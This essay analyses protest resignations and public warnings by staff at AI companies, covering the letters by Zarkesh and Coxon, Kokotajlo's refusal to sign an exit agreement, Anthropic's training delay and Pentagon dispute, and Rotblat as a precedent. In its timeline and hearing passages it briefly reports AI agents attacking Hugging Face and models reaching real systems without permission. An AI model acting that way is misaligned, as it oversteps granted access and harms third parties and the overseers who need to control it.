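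Other evidence makes the announcement look less generous. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, notes that a few weeks earlier METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI, so the six-week delay slows a company that has been speeding up. Shareholders also lost nothing on the day of the announcement, when Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose 15.9%.

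One critic wrote on social media that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as moral restraint. Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan website that mocked the essay, quoted the post and reported that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October. If so, Anthropic had made the decision before the essay and told investors first, citing the need to protect its model weights. This is consistent with Amodei's account, but it means the essay did not reveal a new sacrifice.

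Anthropic's rivals kept working during its delay. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* called the latest frontier model. The effect of one company's delay depends on whether others use the time to catch up or to improve their own safeguards. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, so its response to a closer rival would be informative.

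### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built infrastructure for researchers. He resigned about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. In it, he explained that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

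Zarkesh believes that the founders were sincere, that Anthropic attracts altruistic people, and that Amodei cares greatly about the world. He thinks the trouble comes from this altruism, because people who believe their company will do more good than its rivals want to keep it ahead for altruistic reasons, and so find it easier to compromise on safety to avoid falling behind. He was disturbed by how strong a reason people needed to make a decision that risked the company's position.

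He describes how Anthropic's strategy changed step by step. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He also cites the loss of the pause commitment and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not store its customers' data. Arendt would have recognised this pattern, although Anthropic's staff could leave whenever they liked.

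Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has a reason to stay pessimistic about its rivals, especially Altman. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so the more charitable its staff become about OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own speed. Individuals are also prone to motivated reasoning, the habit of arguing towards the answer one wants, because altruistic people find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh says he did not fully see his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

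He gives Anthropic credit for:

- setting precedents for safety and transparency, and publishing useful alignment research;
- working with politicians on regulation and making people aware of the risks of AI;
- real sacrifices, including its outside evaluators, the training delay and the transfer of many capabilities researchers to safety.

But he thinks the company has sped up the race in three ways. It pushed the frontier itself, helped Chinese developers, who trained their own models on Claude's output, and added to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also thinks its hostile view of its competitors and China has held back cooperation.

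His main example is OpenAI's disclosure, shortly before his letter, of the "perplexity" of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and OpenAI suggested that companies could use it to agree on a pace. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". He admits that OpenAI may prefer this measure because it would suit the company's own position, and that perplexity is a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which relays a Business Insider report, he was annoyed that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure only one sentence. He asked Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other.

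In the race model, the disclosure could raise or lower the risk of disaster. Companies that know exactly how close they are have more reason to cut corners, unless they use the knowledge to make an agreement, which the model does not allow. Zarkesh's hopes therefore depend on enmity falling at the same time. In the table, halving the enmity between two companies reduced the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, much more than removing the newcomer did at 0.7.

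Like others who leave, Zarkesh has a motive to conclude that he was right to go. He says his views grew firmer over hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, but those conversations are biased too, because people at a rival company will rarely tell a visitor that their own company is untrustworthy. His old job was building AI systems, so he had less reason than a safety researcher to think that staying would reduce the harm.

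### The company's defence

Amodei's essay came out before the final version of Zarkesh's letter and does not answer it directly, but it addresses most of the charges. He admits there is "a real tension" in the company's position, because a leading company can pull others upward more strongly but also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension but has often given up revenue or much of its lead to keep to its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

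He also denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic's reasoning always favours staying ahead, but it also weakens the case for doing so. thezvi made this point, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a poor bargain if even the best safety practices are nowhere near good enough.

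Anthropic's founders have some evidence for their distrust of OpenAI, even if that distrust is also convenient for them. They had worked there, and people who left after them said OpenAI had broken a promise of computing power and used exit agreements that barred them from criticising it. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes. According to IT之家, he remembers being frightened because OpenAI's leaders seemed not to take some risks seriously enough, though he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman.

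Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. thezvi complained that Amodei explains neither why he thinks it is possible nor how the company would find out if it was wrong. Unless Anthropic says how it would find out, outsiders cannot tell whether it would keep that promise.

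Amodei's most important reply to Zarkesh may be his request for laws that would also apply to Anthropic. The Associated Press report lists mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, evaluators inside companies, and rules that would block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Under such laws, a company could slow down without losing its place to a less careful rival, and the replacement argument would be much weaker. Amodei also welcomed the new American hotline with China for AI incidents.

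Zarkesh expects every company's proposals to reflect its own interests to some degree. He worries that Anthropic would find it hard to support a rule that was good for safety but bad for its competitive position, because there will be reasonable objections to almost any rule. The November delay is some evidence that the company will slow down for safety, but six weeks is a short delay, and the company could choose when to end it. Supporting a binding rule that favoured OpenAI would be much stronger evidence.

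The company's critics also make a complaint that no such law would address. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but says that when they build AI anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This is Williams's precedent effect applied to a company, and Anthropic, unlike George, is prominent enough for others to copy.

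### The Pentagon finds another supplier

In 2026 Anthropic refused part of a job, and a rival took it. Anthropic had been working with the US Department of Defense and the data-analysis company Palantir, and The Decoder counted this work among the compromises that came with the company's growth. In February the department, by then renamed the Department of War, insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human control.

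The talks collapsed on 27 February, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. xAI had reportedly accepted the government's terms a few days earlier. The harm model's r was therefore close to 1.

It is less clear that OpenAI, the successor, was less careful. Altman said OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Critics replied that the agreement relied on existing law, which the government could interpret as it liked, so it might not stop the uses that Anthropic had refused. A few days later OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal may have made it harder for OpenAI to accept weak terms in public, which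 Anthropic could not have achieved by quietly agreeing to the work.

Some of the pressure on OpenAI came from its own staff. In an open letter quoted on Reece's blog (2026), employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic and accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They said this would work only if none of the companies knew where the others stood. The employees showed the trust that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought cooperation needed, and they showed it sooner than the chief executives did.

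Amodei explained the failed deal to his staff in a long memo, which leaked. Heath (2026) was struck by its "clear, abject disdain" for Altman. The military contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small beside Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to lose it, although the government's wider retaliation threatened to cost it more. By refusing the department's terms, Anthropic showed that it would lose business over a principle. The way it lost the contract also gave its leaders one more reason to distrust the company they had left.

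## What can a public departure achieve that staying cannot?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI took the work within hours, but the refusal may still have limited the terms OpenAI could publicly accept. A researcher who resigns publicly may hope for a similar effect. No matter who replaces her, she can speak more freely, inform people outside the company and discourage recruits, and her departure gives her colleagues an occasion to say what they think.

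The harm model leaves these effects out, but they are easy to add. Suppose the careful engineer works on a project with 100 building posts. She does 40 units of harm and everybody else does 70. If her employer is certain to replace her with somebody like the others, a quiet departure raises the total by 30 units, to 7,000. A public departure also has some chance, p, of cutting the whole project's harm by a share x. It is better than staying if

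p × x × 7,000 > 30.

A one-in-twenty chance of cutting the harm by a tenth is worth 35 units, just enough to outweigh the extra 30. A one-in-fifty chance is worth only 14. A small chance may be enough because her warning could affect all 100 posts, whereas her care improves only one. But she can only guess at p, while the extra 30 units are certain.

She also gives up whatever influence she had inside, and she can do that only once. If her objections would have prevented another 20 units over the years, the warning has to prevent 50 to make up for the loss. Senior people lose more influence by leaving, though they may also get more attention.

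A departing researcher's public warning could reduce or increase harm through its effect on recruitment. Suppose it lowers the chance of refilling the post from 1 to 0.8 but mostly deters scrupulous applicants, so that the likely successor's care, measured as the share of 100 units of harm they would prevent, falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected harm from the post is then 0.8 × 90, or 72 units, slightly more than the 70 expected without the warning.

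### A contract that only a refuser could reveal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that departing staff had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. By refusing, Kokotajlo apparently gave up a sizeable stake, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026).

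OpenAI's exit agreement also barred people from acknowledging that it existed, so those who signed could not warn anyone about it. Employees who stayed had no exit papers to show, so only someone who left and refused to sign could freely describe the terms. After Vox published an investigation of them in May 2024, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had removed the provision from its recent exit papers. Engadget noted that the provision might still bind some people who had already left.

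In June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They argued that governments did not oversee the companies effectively, so employees were among the few people who could hold them accountable. They said confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies. They asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raised safety concerns, to support an anonymous way of alerting regulators and the public, to tolerate open criticism, and to stop using agreements that prevented it.

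Lawmakers have acted more slowly than OpenAI did. News Anyway still listed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act as a proposal in May 2026, and that autumn a written statement to a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents still called for such protections.

Google DeepMind's staff in Britain later found a similar clause in their contracts, which barred them from criticising the company for life. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, the senior researcher Andreas Kirsch complained about it in a formal disclosure in September 2026, and nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work and posted the clause on X on 21 October. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had also resigned over military work, described it to the BBC the same day.

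Her interview led current staff to check their contracts, and dozens of them discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. By 3 November Google had removed the lifetime part from contracts for new employees. Existing contracts did not change, and Google said only that it had changed the terms "recently", so it may have started making the change before the two researchers spoke. Still, one man made the same complaint from inside the company and then from outside, and Google made concessions within two weeks of the second attempt.

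Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of such a clause that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show something such as a crime, a breach of the law or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who thinks her employer's lawful military contracts are immoral may not qualify. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but thought it would still intimidate people.

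These companies could give way cheaply, since changing a contract does not delay a product. Jacob Coxon asked for something much more expensive.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Former staff had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. His move took him from one frontier company to another, where he went on doing the same kind of work.

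He resigned on 8 September after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. He also thought its staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China.

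So, unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon was not exposing a hidden wrong, and the danger he described was already known. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Coxon added, in the extract in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private.

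He also directly asked researchers at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should put their heads down because it was happening anyway or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was challenging the replacement argument's first premise. The work may be certain to go ahead if each researcher decides alone, but less certain if many demand changes together.

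Two senior colleagues who stayed then supported part of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and Samuel Marks added, in a passage quoted by Nolan, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Readers could check the account of Coxon, who had given up money but no longer worked there, against those of two employees who knew the company's current state but were still paid by it.

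The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, calls what followed a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion start to voice it once they see others do so. Such cascades are hard to predict because a small difference in one person's willingness to speak can stop them. Suppose that in a team of five, the first member will speak regardless, the second if one other person has spoken, the third if two have, and so on. All five end up speaking. But if the second member waits for two others instead of one, only the first speaks.

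thezvi's latest example was Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. That fits a cascade, but O'Callahan's statement, as thezvi quotes it, does not mention Coxon. Many employees had also stopped hiding their opinions before September, since more than 1,300 of them, according to Nolan, had signed July's letter about slowing AI.

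### What had already happened

Within a week, Coxon's post had more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. He appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News, and the heads of AI companies were soon calling for a slowdown. The order of events in 2026 makes it harder to conclude that he caused those calls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack that OpenAI later traces to its own agents |
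| Late July | Employees of frontier AI companies publish their letter; Anthropic says its models also reached real systems without permission |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their training |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Hubinger and Marks publicly agree with parts of his warning |
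| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes an essay on slowing down; Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| By 15 September | President Trump dismisses the calls for restraint |

Pachocki wrote two days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted him. Mint's *Anthropic researcher quits over industry's rush to build self-improving AI* reports that Amodei had also repeatedly urged the industry to slow down before then. Amodei's essay went further by committing Anthropic to let in outside evaluators. An embarrassed company could write such an essay in four days, but Amodei may have been working on it for weeks. Drafts or internal messages could settle this, but neither is public.

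There is better evidence that Coxon affected public attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in it, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Neither reached nearly as large an audience. But Sharma wrote before AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that Coxon himself thinks the summer's cyberattacks explain the reaction. Coxon's wording was also plainer than Sharma's, so the comparison does not show whether the circumstances or the message mattered more.

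Whistleblowers may be replaceable too. With the public already alarmed and hundreds of employees openly worried, someone else might have resigned with a similar warning a few weeks later. Coxon's contribution would then be that the warning came a few weeks earlier, plus any advantage his message had over the next person's. If that is right, p in the calculation above should be the chance that the warning achieves something no later warning would have.

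### Rotblat's influence after Los Alamos

Security officers made Joseph Rotblat keep his reason for leaving Los Alamos in 1944 secret, so his departure had none of the effects a public one can have. Speaking openly would have revealed the existence of the bomb during the war. Coxon could speak because his warning contained no secrets.

Rotblat's influence came later and by other means. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. He helped organise the first meeting in 1957, in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and ran the Pugwash Conferences as secretary-general until 1973. The conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, mostly in private, and participants could take ideas back to their governments.

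*Retrospective* (Holdren, 2005) records that Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for trying to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international affairs. Holdren had been a leader of Pugwash, so he was not neutral. It is hard to say how much Pugwash's meetings contributed to any treaty, because the governments that signed had their own reasons for doing so.

For most of his Pugwash career, people listened to Rotblat because he was a physicist who had worked on the bomb and was prepared to spend decades organising. Few can have listened because he had resigned in protest, since he did not publish his reasons for leaving until 1985. Having been inside the project helped, but eminent outsiders could join the same effort, and most of the other signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had never worked at Los Alamos.

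The press seems to care more about whether an AI critic is a former insider than about how eminent they are. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed the 2024 letter, yet Coxon, a little-known employee, got far more attention two years later. But he became an insider by spending three years helping to build the models he warned about. Anyone thinking of taking a job building such models in order to leave publicly later should weigh the harm the work would do in the meantime and the chance that they will no longer want to leave.

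### Shares and sincerity

Some critics see any warning from an AI company's staff as advertising for a powerful product. Coxon denied in his post that it was a marketing stunt, and he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still owned shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him about them on 9 November, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations after people mocked him online.

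Whether the shares should have damaged his credibility depends on how one thinks his warning affected their price. He stood to gain if talk of extinction makes AI companies look more valuable. But if it makes strict regulation more likely, he was speaking against his own interest, and keeping the shares made his warning more believable. His critics assumed the warning would raise the price, though he was asking for a slowdown that would probably cost OpenAI a great deal.

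thezvi offers another reply to the charge of marketing. Interviews about the risk of extinction tend to come from former employees, because current ones face cultural pressure to keep quiet and sometimes need permission, especially at Anthropic. A company using fear as publicity would have no reason to discourage its staff from spreading it. The reply loses some force because Hubinger and Marks spoke openly and Anthropic's chief executive often warns of catastrophe himself. A company may welcome some alarm while discouraging the kind that ends with a demand to stop.

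### What remains of the attention

A week after the resignation, Understanding AI doubted that it would soon lead to a law, because the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and a global treaty seemed unlikely. thezvi cited figures from the pollster David Shor showing that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

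At the Senate hearing that autumn, one observer found that the senators knew the details of the Hugging Face attack and mostly wanted tougher liability and new legislation. The witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, who did not need to resign to be heard. Kokotajlo also testified, more than two years after leaving OpenAI. He had kept writing about the future of AI. When Pfeiffer and Huo (2026) discussed Coxon's warning on the radio in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*, they drew on Kokotajlo to explain how people might lose control of AI. His influence has outlasted the news of his departure, probably because he kept supplying arguments that journalists and politicians could use.

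NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon told his Stanford audience he was not certain that leaving had been right. He did not rule out that he would have had more impact by "staying and doing safety research", or that he might go back. Ten days later he told a reporter that there was not enough time for safety research and that only political action would slow the companies. He spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, after investors had bought into the largest public offering ever despite his warning.

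The comparison Coxon made at Stanford involves two changes. He worked on pretraining, which meant building models, and one person's care in that job was unlikely to affect how the company used the model. To do safety research he would have had to change jobs, and after only four months at Anthropic he had little influence to lose. For someone in his position, the strongest alternative to leaving publicly was probably a safety job, not the one he left.

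### Pressure from both sides

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued in November 2026 that AI companies behave better when staff object loudly, and sometimes resign, while journalists, experts and campaigners make sure the public hears about it. He thinks this works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear losing staff and recruits. Such pressure can also work faster than legislation.

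One of Wiblin's examples involved no resignation. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law under which the government could stop the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary proved to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of the states' power to regulate AI. After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. By early November, though, it seemed to be offering to let states only set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, not halt a model. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep pressing the company.

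Public pressure won a partial concession there, as it had at Google. Outsiders could apply that pressure only because they had seen the text, and the concession will probably grow only if people inside keep asking for more. A company can respond by restricting cooperation between its staff and outsiders. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, said the lesson for remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI denies that it fired the three for raising concerns.

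Some people are better placed to leave and warn the public, and others to stay and confirm the warning. A pretraining researcher with four months' service gives up little by leaving, and can then say things that his former colleagues cannot. If Hubinger resigned, his warning would probably attract more notice than Coxon's did, but Anthropic would lose its head of alignment research. The next person to leave with a warning would also have one fewer senior colleague inside to confirm it.
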